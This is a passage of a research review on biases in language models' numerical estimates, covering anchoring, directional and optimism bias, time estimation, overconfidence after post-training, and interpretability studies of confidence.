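The human index of about 0.49 lies halfway between the two results, but it reflects different behavior. Even on general-knowledge questions, people give estimates partway between the anchor and what they would otherwise have said, whereas gpt-oss-120B ignored the anchor completely on such questions. On a quiz made up half of known facts and half of invented quantities, the model's average index would be about 0.48, almost the same as the human index, even though the model didn't compromise between the anchor and its own knowledge on a typical question of either kind.

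SynAnchors partly supports this all-or-nothing reading. If a model adopted the anchor completely on some questions and ignored it on the rest, its average index would equal the share of questions on which it was anchored. For GPT-4o, the average was 0.34 and the share was 36.7%. The two figures were similarly close for the other large models. But an index of 0.7 on the anchored questions and 0.13 on the others would fit GPT-4o's results just as well.

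Bose writes that people with partial knowledge rely partly on the anchor, and that the model lacks this intermediate behavior. The experiment can't establish that the model lacks it, because it included no questions on which the model had partial knowledge. Such questions are the most relevant to real estimates. A model asked for the size of a niche software market has usually learned something about similar markets, so it is in neither of the situations Bose tested. Bose also tested only one model.

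### Random numbers and newer models

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, November 2026) covers the newest models with published results. Jhang used 50 questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. The low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5, and the high anchor was the true value times 1.5. One version of the prompt said the number came from an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the quantity was higher or lower. Another attributed the same number to a "reliable reference source". Jhang also asked each question without an anchor.

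When the anchor was random and the model gave a single answer, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average anchoring indices on the log scale. The index was 0.039 for gpt-oss-120B, which fits its results on known facts in Bose's experiment, and about 0.946 for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that ran without its reasoning mode.

Jhang's high anchor was 2.25 times the low one. With an index of 0.946, the estimate after the high anchor is about 2.15 times the estimate after the low one, but with an index of 0.039 it is only 3% higher. Qwen3-8B thus nearly adopted a number that the prompt had described as random. Asking for several estimates at once gave different results.

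The small indices don't show that newer models resist anchors in general. A trial round suggested that GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer too many of the questions correctly, so Jhang left them out of the formal anchoring tests. Huang and colleagues chose the SynAnchors questions to be unfamiliar to models, but newer models have probably learned many of the answers, in which case an anchor shouldn't shift their estimates. The anchors were also all within a factor of 1.5 of the true value, while a number mentioned in a real conversation may be wrong by a factor of ten.

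Earlier studies disagree about whether stronger models are less anchored. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations in which sellers used high opening offers to influence buyers. This worked, but less well on reasoning models. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* tested five models on a pricing scenario, with 20 runs for each anchor. GPT-4o had an anchoring index of 0.13 and GPT-4.5 an index of 0.06, while the other three gave the same answer every time. The study used only one scenario, so those three models could still be anchored when estimating prices they know less about.

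Lou and Sun, by contrast, found persistent anchoring in stronger GPT models. According to Jhang, neither reasoning step by step nor an instruction to ignore the hint removed the anchoring. The type of hint may explain the disagreement. Huang and colleagues describe Lou and Sun's hints as facts and expert opinions, which carry more information than numbers from a slot machine or a random-number generator. A stronger model might follow such hints because it is better at recognizing that they are relevant, though following them after an instruction to ignore them would still be a mistake.

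AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and introduces them in several ways, according to Jhang.

### When following an anchor is reasonable

An estimator who gets a useful hint should combine it with their own guess, much as a user can combine a model's guess with a small sample. Suppose the estimator's own guess has a typical error of s and the hint a typical error of h, both measured in logs. If the errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the hint a weight of

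w = s² / (s² + h²)

and gives the estimator's own guess the rest. If someone then replaces a low hint with a high one, the estimate moves by w times the difference between the hints. The anchoring index of this ideal estimator, on the log scale, is therefore w itself.

| Typical error of own guess | Source of the hint | Best index |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Typically off by a factor of 1.5 | 0.05 |
| Factor of 1.5 | Typically off by a factor of 1.5 | 0.50 |
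| Factor of 3 | Typically off by a factor of 1.5 | 0.88 |
| Factor of 3 | Random number | 0 |

The anchoring index measures how far a number pulls an estimate. Whether that pull is justified depends on where the number came from and what the estimator already knows. An index of 0.88 can therefore be exactly right, while even 0.2 can be a mistake if the number came from spinning a wheel.

By this standard, Tversky and Kahneman's participants were biased. They had seen the number come from a wheel, so the best index was 0, but theirs was 0.36. Qwen3-8B was biased too, since it had been told the number was random. Owusu and Feldman's slot-machine sentences should also have had no effect.

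Bose's results are harder to judge. An ideal estimator would have an index near 0 on facts it knew well, but close to 1 on an invented quantity, where the anchor would be the only information available. gpt-oss-120B behaved this way, and Bose gives equal weight to the view that it was rationally using the only available signal. A better answer might have been that nobody could know the figure, but the task required a number.

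The higher-or-lower questions in SynAnchors are also ambiguous. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether avocado growers use more than 10.85 billion cubic meters of water probably has a reason to mention that number. The anchors in SynAnchors were between half and twice the true value, so a model that had no idea of the answer could have repeated the anchor and been wrong by a factor of two at most. Some of the anchoring that Huang and colleagues measured may therefore have made the estimates more accurate.

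The best test of anchoring keeps the number the same and changes only its source, as Jhang did. A model that doesn't know the answer should shift its estimate much further toward a number from a reliable reference than toward a random one. Questions with well-known answers are a poor test here too, because a model that knows the answer should ignore both. Jhang found no uniform pattern across the six models.

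When a user wants an independent opinion, even a good hint should not influence the model. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight models that graded other systems' answers. When the prompt included information about an earlier score, seven of them, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gave lower grades. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of the number, so part of the fall may have come from presenting the task as a revision. Even if the earlier score was right, a model that follows it adds little information, and a user who sees two similar grades will be more confident than the evidence warrants.

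### Questions with little data

People most need an independent estimate when reliable figures are scarce, as with unpublished statistics, new products and small markets. A model is also likely to be least certain in these cases, so an anchor can distort its estimate the most. Suppose a founder writes that the market for a new kind of sensor is worth about $2 billion and asks whether that sounds right. If the model answers $2.2 billion, the founder can't tell from the answer whether the model reached a similar figure on its own or slightly adjusted the one it was given. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) describes how suggested prices can influence a model's recommendations in the same way.

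The anchor can also come from a web search that returns a figure for the wrong group, as may have happened in Hobor and colleagues' tests. Telling the model to think carefully about the question didn't reliably reduce anchoring in SynAnchors, so leaving the number out of the request is safer.

If the question has to include the number, a user can repeat the researchers' experiment. The founder could ask the question in two new conversations, mentioning $1 billion in one and $5 billion in the other. Answers of $1.2 billion and $4.6 billion give an index of 0.85, which suggests that the model has little information of its own. Answers of $2.4 billion and $2.6 billion give an index of 0.05. Repeating each version a few times would help account for random variation. But a low index would show only that the model is certain of its estimate, and Owusu and Feldman's models resisted anchors just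 as well when they were confidently wrong.

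## Tests for optimism and other directional bias

An anchor pulls an estimate toward a number in the question. Estimates can also lean high or low when the question contains no such number. To detect this, researchers need a measure of error that keeps its sign. On a log scale it is

signed error = log₁₀(estimate / true value).

The signed error is the base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value, so it is +0.30 when the estimate is twice the true value and −0.30 when it is half. If the average over many questions is well above zero, the model tends to overestimate.

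An average error near zero can hide two opposite biases. Suppose a model estimates the costs of 50 building projects at twice their true values, and the durations of another 50 at half. Its average signed error is zero on a log scale. Suppose also that five of the true costs fall below its 90% intervals and five of the true durations fall above them. Coverage is exactly 90% and the misses are evenly split, so the model looks well calibrated. But someone who asks only about costs will always get an estimate that is too high.

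On Fermi questions, all 15 small models in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tended to overestimate quantities below a million and underestimate quantities above a billion.

As in QuantSightBench, grouping questions by the true value can produce this pattern by itself, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the models misjudge small and large quantities in different ways. A model that answered "ten million" to every question would show the same pattern, as would any unsure estimator who avoids extreme answers.

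### Asking about success and failure

Signed errors require true values. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure bias without them. They wrote 60 short scenarios about subjects such as exams, small businesses and exercise routines. In one, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material, but finds some topics less familiar than others. The model estimates the chance that the student passes and, separately, the chance that the student doesn't pass. The two should add up to 100%. The score for each scenario is

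Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

with both probabilities in percent. In one example, GPT-5.4 gave a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing, so its score was 72 − 80 = −8. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. The table shows the averages for 16 models.

| Model | Skew | Model | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | +16.6 | Mistral Small | +9.6 |
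| Llama 3.3 70B | +13.1 | gpt-oss-120B | +6.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 |
| Mistral Large | +12.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | +5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | +11.2 | GLM-4.5-Air | +5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +10.3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +9.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 |

Fourteen models had positive scores, and only Anthropic's two larger models had negative ones. On 15 control questions that stated the probability or allowed the model to calculate it, such as the chance of drawing a heart, the average score was zero.

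The scores kept the same sign under three versions of the instructions and two temperature settings. Describing the person in the scenario as "you" or "your friend" changed the score by less than two points, so the models probably weren't flattering the user. A warning that AI systems tend to be too optimistic lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate by only 3.6 points. The average score across 17 models was also similar in all six languages, between +6.5 and +8.1.

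Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven base models with their post-trained chat versions. After post-training, the scores of all five Qwen models fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points, while those of all four Llama models rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points. Gemma 2 2B rose from −17.5 to +36.0. Post-training can therefore change the score substantially in either direction. However, two of the Llama base models gave unusable answers about 40% of the time, so their starting scores are less reliable.

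In these comparisons, some models not made by Anthropic also had negative scores. The chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B scored −21.4 and −15.5, much lower than either Claude model. Qwen3-32B, which was included only in the language comparison, had slightly negative scores in all six languages.

### Optimism or incoherence

The formula has a more basic problem, which is easier to see after rearranging it:

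Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

The score stays the same when success and failure are swapped, so it can't depend on which outcome is the good one.

| Forecaster | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always too optimistic | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| Always too pessimistic | 40% | 60% | 0 |
| Overrates whichever outcome the question names | 70% | 50% | +20 |

The score is the sum of a model's two probabilities, in percent, minus 100, so an optimistic model scores zero if its probabilities add up to 100%. The score is positive when the model overrates whatever the question asks about, good or bad. In Cho and Koshiyama's introductory example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. This sounds optimistic, but the score is −15, which counts as pessimistic.

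They recognize this for GPT-5.4-mini, whose positive score they attribute to "joint inflation" of both probabilities. Their averages for six models allow a better comparison. The last column below gives a single estimate for each model, the average of its stated chance of success and 100% minus its stated chance of failure.

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Combined chance of success |
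|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 46.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47.3% |

The supposedly pessimistic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated success slightly more likely than Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The scenarios are invented, so nobody knows whether 46% or 51% is more accurate. OptimismBench therefore shows that the models' probabilities are incoherent, but it doesn't show that the models are optimistic.

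The same problem affects a smaller test in which seven models rated how strongly they would recommend an action and its alternative. The two ratings added up to less than 100 for six of the models, and to only about 63 for GPT-5.4. Cho and Koshiyama interpret this as caution about acting, but the models may have been reluctant to recommend anything strongly. When the models rated the importance of opportunities and risks, the totals were well above 100. These high totals are not a sign of optimism, because a bold business plan can have both large opportunities and large risks.

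*More or Less Wrong* (2025) tested models on questions they had to answer with "more", "less" or "equal". Including one of these words in the question made the models' wrong answers more likely to be that word. The effect was weaker in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet than in smaller models.

For quantities, these results are most relevant to questions about a threshold. A model with a positive score might give a 60% chance that a project costs more than $1 million and a 55% chance that it costs less. A user who asks only one question gets an answer that depends on the wording, while asking both would reveal the inconsistency. But the score doesn't predict whether the model's estimate of the cost will be too high or too low. Optimism can also bias estimates in either direction, since an optimistic founder overestimates sales and underestimates costs.

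### Forecasts of stock returns

Stock returns are a better test of optimism, because a higher return is good news for the investor and the actual return is on record. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns without naming the stock. They asked it for the next month's expected return, a low value that the return had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The low and high values form an 80% interval. An earlier version of the study, from February 2025, used a much larger sample.

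| | February 2025 version | December 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 10,000 | 485 |
| Average forecast | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Average past return in the data provided | 1.4% | 1.38% |
| Average actual return in the next month | 1.15% | 1.12% |
| Coverage of GPT-4o's 80% intervals | 76.9% | 69.3% |
| Coverage of intervals taken from past returns | 79.0% | 78.0% |

GPT-4o's forecasts were too high in both versions. Monthly returns vary so much that the gap between forecasts and actual returns in the smaller sample could be due to chance (p = 0.11), but with 10,000 cases the gap was highly significant.

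GPT-4o's forecasts were above the past average both for stocks with poor past returns and for stocks with very good ones, though the gap was larger for stocks with poor returns. Caution about extreme values can't explain this, because a cautious forecaster would raise the forecast for the stocks with poor returns but lower it for those with very good ones. GPT-4o also predicted a negative return in fewer than 1% of cases. When Chen and colleagues asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, the mean answer was 4.11%. An investment that grew at that rate every month would reach about 126 times its original value in ten years.

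GPT-4o's expected return was too high, but the upper end of its interval was too low. In the December version, 19.3% of actual returns were above the interval and 11.4% were below it, compared with 10% on each side for a calibrated forecaster. Individual stocks occasionally rise very sharply, and the intervals didn't allow enough for this.

The choice of stocks doesn't easily explain the drop in coverage from 76.9% to 69.3%, because the coverage of intervals taken from past returns fell by only one percentage point. The prompt or the version of GPT-4o may have changed between the two studies.

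GPT-4o also relied too much on recent returns. Chen and colleagues gave it the previous twelve weeks of data for ten stocks and had it rank them by expected return in the coming week. They repeated this for 1,283 contests that people had also entered. GPT-4o weighted the latest week more than ten times as heavily as the week before, while people weighted it about three times as heavily. Weekly returns tended to reverse, so GPT-4o's rankings were slightly worse than random ones.

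In another experiment, GPT-4o predicted the direction of the whole market from artificial returns. In one set of returns, good months usually followed good months, and in another, bad months usually followed good ones. GPT-4o's predictions gave the latest month a weight of 6.6 in the first set and 5.9 in the second, so it expected the latest movement to continue almost as strongly when the data showed the opposite pattern.

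This habit will tend to make forecasts too high after the market rises and too low after it falls. These errors may largely cancel out over several decades, but an investor who asks for a single forecast after a strong month gets only the upward error.

Even for one model and one type of asset, the format of the data also affected the direction of the bias. GPT-4o forecast returns above the historical average when given a bar chart of past returns, but below it when given a line chart of the corresponding prices. The difference was 1.76 percentage points, almost three times the gap between its forecasts and the past average in the main experiment.

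### How long a model thinks its own work will take

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a haiku or debugging code, and then timed them.

| Model | Median ratio of estimated to actual time | Correlation between estimated and actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
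| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o typically gave estimates about four to six times too long, often because they gave the time a person would need. The two small models tended to underestimate. OLMo3-7B's estimates were 1.79 times the actual duration for easy tasks but only 0.39 times for very hard ones. Garikaparthi grouped these tasks by a difficulty label, not by measured time, so the pattern isn't just an effect of sorting by outcome. However, OLMo3-7B's estimates had almost no correlation with how long tasks took.

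A model has little basis for estimating how long it will take, because its speed depends on the hardware and the number of other users, and it can't observe either. When GPT-5 ran at high instead of minimal reasoning effort, its median ratio fell from 7.78 to 3.78. Garikaparthi attributes this to the longer running time, which happened to bring the actual duration closer to the time a human would take.

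On longer tasks that required tools, GPT-5 again overestimated the duration of every task, by a factor of 5.9 to 26. GPT-4o overestimated by a factor of more than ten on two tasks that took it about ten seconds each, but its estimates were too short for three of the four tasks that took about ten minutes.

### How long a task takes a person

Models have read a great deal about how long work takes people, so they should estimate this better. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their working time. Claude saw only the title and description of each task, while the developers knew the code. On a log scale, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual times, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. Claude ranked the tasks by length nearly as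 well as the developers did, with a correlation of 0.44 against 0.50.

Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Some of this is unavoidable for an estimator with limited information. If the logs of the estimates and actual times follow bell curves with a correlation of r, the log of the best possible estimate rises on average by only r² for each unit increase in the log of the actual time. With r = 0.46, r² is about 0.21. The best estimates for tasks that take nine times as long as a typical one would then average only 9^0.21, or about 1.6, times the typical length, and those for tasks that take a ninth as long would average the typical length divided by about 1.6.

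Grouping the tasks by Claude's estimate would show whether users could correct for any of this. Anthropic doesn't report that comparison, but it did find that Claude tended to overestimate overall, and the limited correlation doesn't explain that tendency.

Two newer models had similar problems. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how many minutes an expert would need for tasks from two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the estimates varied too little to separate the longer tasks well. On Cybench, a set of computer security challenges, both models ranked the tasks roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times. Part of the overestimate may arise because the actual Cybench times come from the first people to solve each challenge in a competition, who are faster than a typical expert.

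METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) found a tendency in the same direction with GPT-5. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had GPT-5 read records of programming work done with Claude Code and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. On average, its estimates were within a factor of two to three of estimates by METR's staff, and most of the 34 estimates were longer than the staff's. The staff's figures were also estimates, not measured times, so they may have been too short. But METR gives some reasons to suspect that GPT-5's were too long. GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful when the user had just stopped, and it couldn't detect when later work undid earlier progress.

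The direction of such errors matters when researchers combine many estimates. Anthropic used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI. The estimates averaged about 90 minutes, and the estimated time saving was about 80%. If a task takes 18 minutes with AI, the saving is 80% if it would have taken 90 minutes without AI, but 70% if it would have taken 60. Averaging over 100,000 conversations removes most of the random error but none of the shared upward bias.

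### Whether one direction holds across subjects

The direction of bias varied across these tests. The models in OpenEstimate tended to overestimate unpublished statistics, while those in Hobor and colleagues' study underestimated health percentages. The larger models usually overestimated durations, but GPT-4o underestimated some of its longest tasks, and the direction of bias in its stock forecasts depended on the type of chart. Most of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so even the consistent findings may not apply to current models.

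Most commonly, estimates vary less than the true values, so models overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Lowering every estimate would make the underestimates worse. A company that wants to know whether a model overestimates its repair times would have to test the model on the company's completed repairs, with the prompt it plans to use.

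## What happens inside the model

A model might give narrow intervals because it has no information about how uncertain it should be, or because it has that information but fails to use it. Researchers have proposed explanations for narrow intervals and for anchoring, and some have tested them by examining or altering a model's internal calculations.

### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues explain the flat coverage in FermiEval with what they call a perception tunnel. They assume that a model infers a full probability distribution for the answer but bases each response on only a slice of it, as if that slice were the whole distribution. The slice always holds the same share of the probability, β, but its position is random.

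To see what coverage this predicts, describe each value by the probability that lies below it, so that the full distribution runs from 0 to 1. The slice runs from a random point I, anywhere between 0 and 1 − β, to I + β. An interval with nominal level 1 − α leaves out α/2 of the slice at each end:

lower end = I + β × α/2

upper end = I + β × (1 − α/2)

Wherever the slice starts, the interval contains a fraction β(1 − α) of the full distribution. The paper's appendix gives this as (1 − α)/β, which must be an error because it can exceed 1. If the full distribution is calibrated, β(1 − α) is also the interval's coverage. The table compares this prediction with GPT-4o-mini's results and with a simpler theory, that the model gives the same interval whatever percentage the prompt requests.

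| Requested level | Perception tunnel, β = 0.65 | Same interval at every level | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 62% | not tested |
| 90% | 59% | 62% | 63% |
| 95% | 62% | 62% | 59% |
| 99% | 64% | 62% | 64% |

Allowing for chance, the tunnel theory fits the data reasonably well, but slightly worse than the simpler theory. Its good match at 99% is also guaranteed, because Epstein and colleagues suggest estimating β from the value at which coverage levels off.

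The forecasts in QuantSightBench give the tunnel some support. Coverage rose by less than the requested level, so the shortfall grew. With β = 0.83, which matches GPT-5.1's coverage at 90%, the tunnel predicts that the shortfall grows from 14 points at the 80% level to 16 at 95%. If the intervals were too narrow by the same factor at every level, the shortfall would instead shrink from about 17 points to 12. However, any model that responds too weakly to the requested percentage could show a growing shortfall, with or without a random slice.

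The theory also predicts that many answers to the same question together contain the missing tails. Because I is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 − β, the α/2 quantile of the lower ends lies at

β × α/2 + (1 − β) × α/2 = α/2,

which is where the lower end of a correct interval belongs. The same holds for the upper end, and β drops out, so nobody needs to know how wide the slice is. For a 90% interval, one would take the 5% quantile of the lower ends and the 95% quantile of the upper ends. Taking the median of each wouldn't help, because with β = 0.65 the resulting interval would still hold only 59% of the distribution.

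Epstein and colleagues considered a repeated-sampling experiment that could refute the theory, but dropped it because of the cost. With β = 0.65, the lower end of a 90% interval should move between the 3% and 38% points of the distribution from one run to the next, and the upper end should move with it. If a model gave nearly the same interval every time, the theory would be wrong for that model. It would also be wrong if 50% intervals contained the truth about 60% of the time, as they would if the model ignored the percentage. If an interval combining the runs still missed the truth too often, either the slices aren't random or the full distribution is too narrow.

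One result counts against the theory. If the slices fell at random, averaging many answers should bring an estimate closer to the truth, but Zou and Liu found no improvement when they averaged 20 answers from Gemini. This evidence is indirect because their questions were about the strength of statistical effects, not Fermi estimates.

### Signs of a wider distribution

The tunnel theory requires a model to have a wider distribution than its stated ranges suggest, and GPT-4o-mini apparently does. Epstein and colleagues built intervals from its first-token probabilities, and these contained the true value much more often than its stated ranges did. At the 90% level, they contained it 85% of the time.

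The two formats also differed in that the model could reason briefly before stating a range but had to give the single exponent immediately. In an appendix, Epstein and colleagues suggest that reasoning itself narrows the distribution. They define a "tunnel index" for the size of this effect but don't measure it.

The piano tuner example shows how this could happen. Three uncertain inputs gave the estimate a typical error of 0.52 on the log scale. If a model writes down values for two of them and then treats those values as known, its intervals reflect only the third input's error of 0.30. Its 90% intervals would be 58% as wide as they should be and would contain the truth 66% of the time, close to GPT-4o-mini's 63%. But coverage would rise to 86% for its 99% intervals, so this can't explain the flat coverage. In QuantSightBench, more reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage, so reasoning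 doesn't always make intervals less reliable.

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, looked inside Llama 2 7B for information about the spread of its guesses. They gave the model sequences of numbers, mostly artificial curves with added noise, and sampled 100 guesses for the next number. They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict the distribution of those guesses from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The probe used only activations from before the model wrote any digit of its guess.

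The probe identified the right power of ten more than 90% of the time, and it closely estimated the range holding the middle half of the model's sampled guesses. The activations therefore contain information about how much the model's guesses will vary. This is some of the only evidence from inside a model about the width of ranges, but Piskorz and colleagues studied the spread of sampled guesses, not the ranges a model states. Nobody knows whether a model uses this information when it writes a range.

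### How post-training changes confidence

Post-training is another possible cause of overconfidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense compared base and post-trained versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on multiple-choice questions. They grouped answers by the probability the model gave them and averaged the gap between that probability and the share of correct answers.

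The gap was 6 percentage points for the base models and 19 for the post-trained ones. It rose to 22 points when the prompt used the chat format, which labels each piece of text as the user's or the assistant's. Accuracy improved only from 68% to 73%.

When the models had to state a percentage, however, the base models also did badly. Their average gap was 39 points, compared with 61 for the post-trained models in the chat format. Post-training made stated confidence worse, but it can't be the only reason the models did badly.

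Post-training usually has several stages. A model first learns to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. It may then learn which of two answers people preferred, using many such pairs. In a later stage, reinforcement learning rewards correct answers on tasks that a program can check, such as math problems.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined versions of Tülu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B, saved after each training stage. The probabilities for the first token became more concentrated at every stage. The final model made 852 errors that met the study's criterion for high confidence, compared with 621 after preference training and about 62 for the base model.

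Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always increase overconfidence. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, reduced the gap between its confidence and accuracy to 3.4 points. Reinforcement learning on the same data left a gap of 13.5 points. The data included exercises in which the model judged its own answers, which may explain why fine-tuning helped here but not in Tülu 3.

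Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* that the training method also affects the stage at which a model's confidence predicts whether it will be right. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems in several ways and measured its confidence by how concentrated its token probabilities were before, during and after reasoning. Before reasoning, the original model was more confident about a problem it would solve than about one it wouldn't in 59% of comparisons, where 50% is chance. After reinforcement learning the figure was 32%, so the model was usually more confident about the problem it wouldn't solve.

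After reasoning, the same reinforcement-learning model had the most useful confidence. Counting only its most confident 10% of solutions in a majority vote raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filtering lowered accuracy from 58.5% to 53.5% for a version trained to match a larger model's token probabilities, because its wrong solutions tended to become more confident than its correct ones toward the end.

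Training incentives are a plausible explanation for the general trend. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces overconfidence to preference training, in which the people comparing answers were biased against expressions of uncertainty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Similarly, a numeric test that scores only a model's best estimate gives developers no reason to train it to state ranges of the right width.

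None of these studies measured intervals. FermiEval did, but it tested only post-trained models, so it can't show whether their base versions would have given wider intervals.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They put the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. They measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to the word "true", the percentage it stated, and the rating it chose from "very low" to "very high". The table shows, in percentage points, how much higher confidence was when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

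| Models and questions | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Choice of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, multiple choice | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| Six open models, math problems with numeric answers | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.2, multiple choice | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

On the multiple-choice questions, the researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time. The model's confidence in the four added up to an average of 198% to 315%, depending on the measure, when it should have added up to 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model implicitly treats any answer in its own turn as one it had good reason to give. It may also have learned that text in the assistant's turn is usually correct, because most of its training examples were.

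For stated percentages on the multiple-choice questions, the effect was 35 points for Qwen3-30B but only 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. The percentage question also used "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which might account for a small part of the effect.

*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models did not grow more confident as they built on their own answers over five turns of conversation, although they might be expected to if they favor those answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by about 3 points on average, while GPT-5.2's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed. The test used only about 15 comparisons per model, and confidence on factual and technical questions was already between 98% and 100%, so it could hardly rise.

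### Where a stated percentage comes from

A model might work out its confidence while answering, or only when someone asks for it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigated this using trivia questions, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers took the activations at the line break after an uncertain answer and inserted them at the same place after a confident one. The model then reported lower confidence, although the question and answer hadn't changed. The reverse swap raised its reported confidence.

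A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break could not depend on the confidence question that followed. The model must therefore have formed at least part of its assessment along with the answer. These activations also predicted stated confidence better than the answer's token probabilities alone did, which suggests that stated confidence reflects more than how likely the wording was.

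Overconfidence may depend on a fairly small part of the network. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two 3-billion-parameter models that had given wrong answers with high confidence. They compared how strongly each model preferred high confidence numbers to low ones when the prompt contained its wrong answer and when it contained the correct one. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between components eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

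Changing the ten most important components also reduced the gap between Llama 3.2 3B's confidence and accuracy from 57 points to 2. But its confidence may still not have distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.161, about what a model would get by stating 20% confidence every time if 20% of its answers were correct. Reducing overconfidence this way could make the percentages right on average but useless for deciding which answers to rely on.

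### How much each part of the prompt contributes

Anchoring studies have measured both models' outputs and their internal workings. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured the outputs of six small models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, on questions like the one about African countries in the United Nations. The study built its prompts from four parts: an opening sentence, a higher-or-lower question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor. It ran all 16 combinations of these parts and calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100%.

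An anchor's Banzhaf value measures its contribution to an answer. It is the average change in the answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to each of the eight combinations of the prompt's other parts. The higher anchor usually raised the estimates. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median increase across models was 7.2 percentage points, an anchoring index of about 0.13. But in GPT-Neo-125M, the anchor's average contribution often fell even though the estimate rose.

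This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because Valencia-Clavijo averaged the contributions over all 101 possible answers with equal weight. If an anchor of 65 raises the log-probability of high answers and lowers that of low answers by the same amount, the estimate goes up but the average contribution stays at zero. The average is therefore a poor measure of the direction in which an anchor shifts the estimate. Valencia-Clavijo makes no claim about what happens inside the network.

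### Restoring parts of the calculation

Huang and colleagues used activation patching to study Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a question normally and saved all the activations. They then added noise to important words, including the anchor, which changed the model's answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run with the original activation restored for one word at one layer. If this moved the answer's probabilities back toward their original values, that activation had contributed to the original answer.

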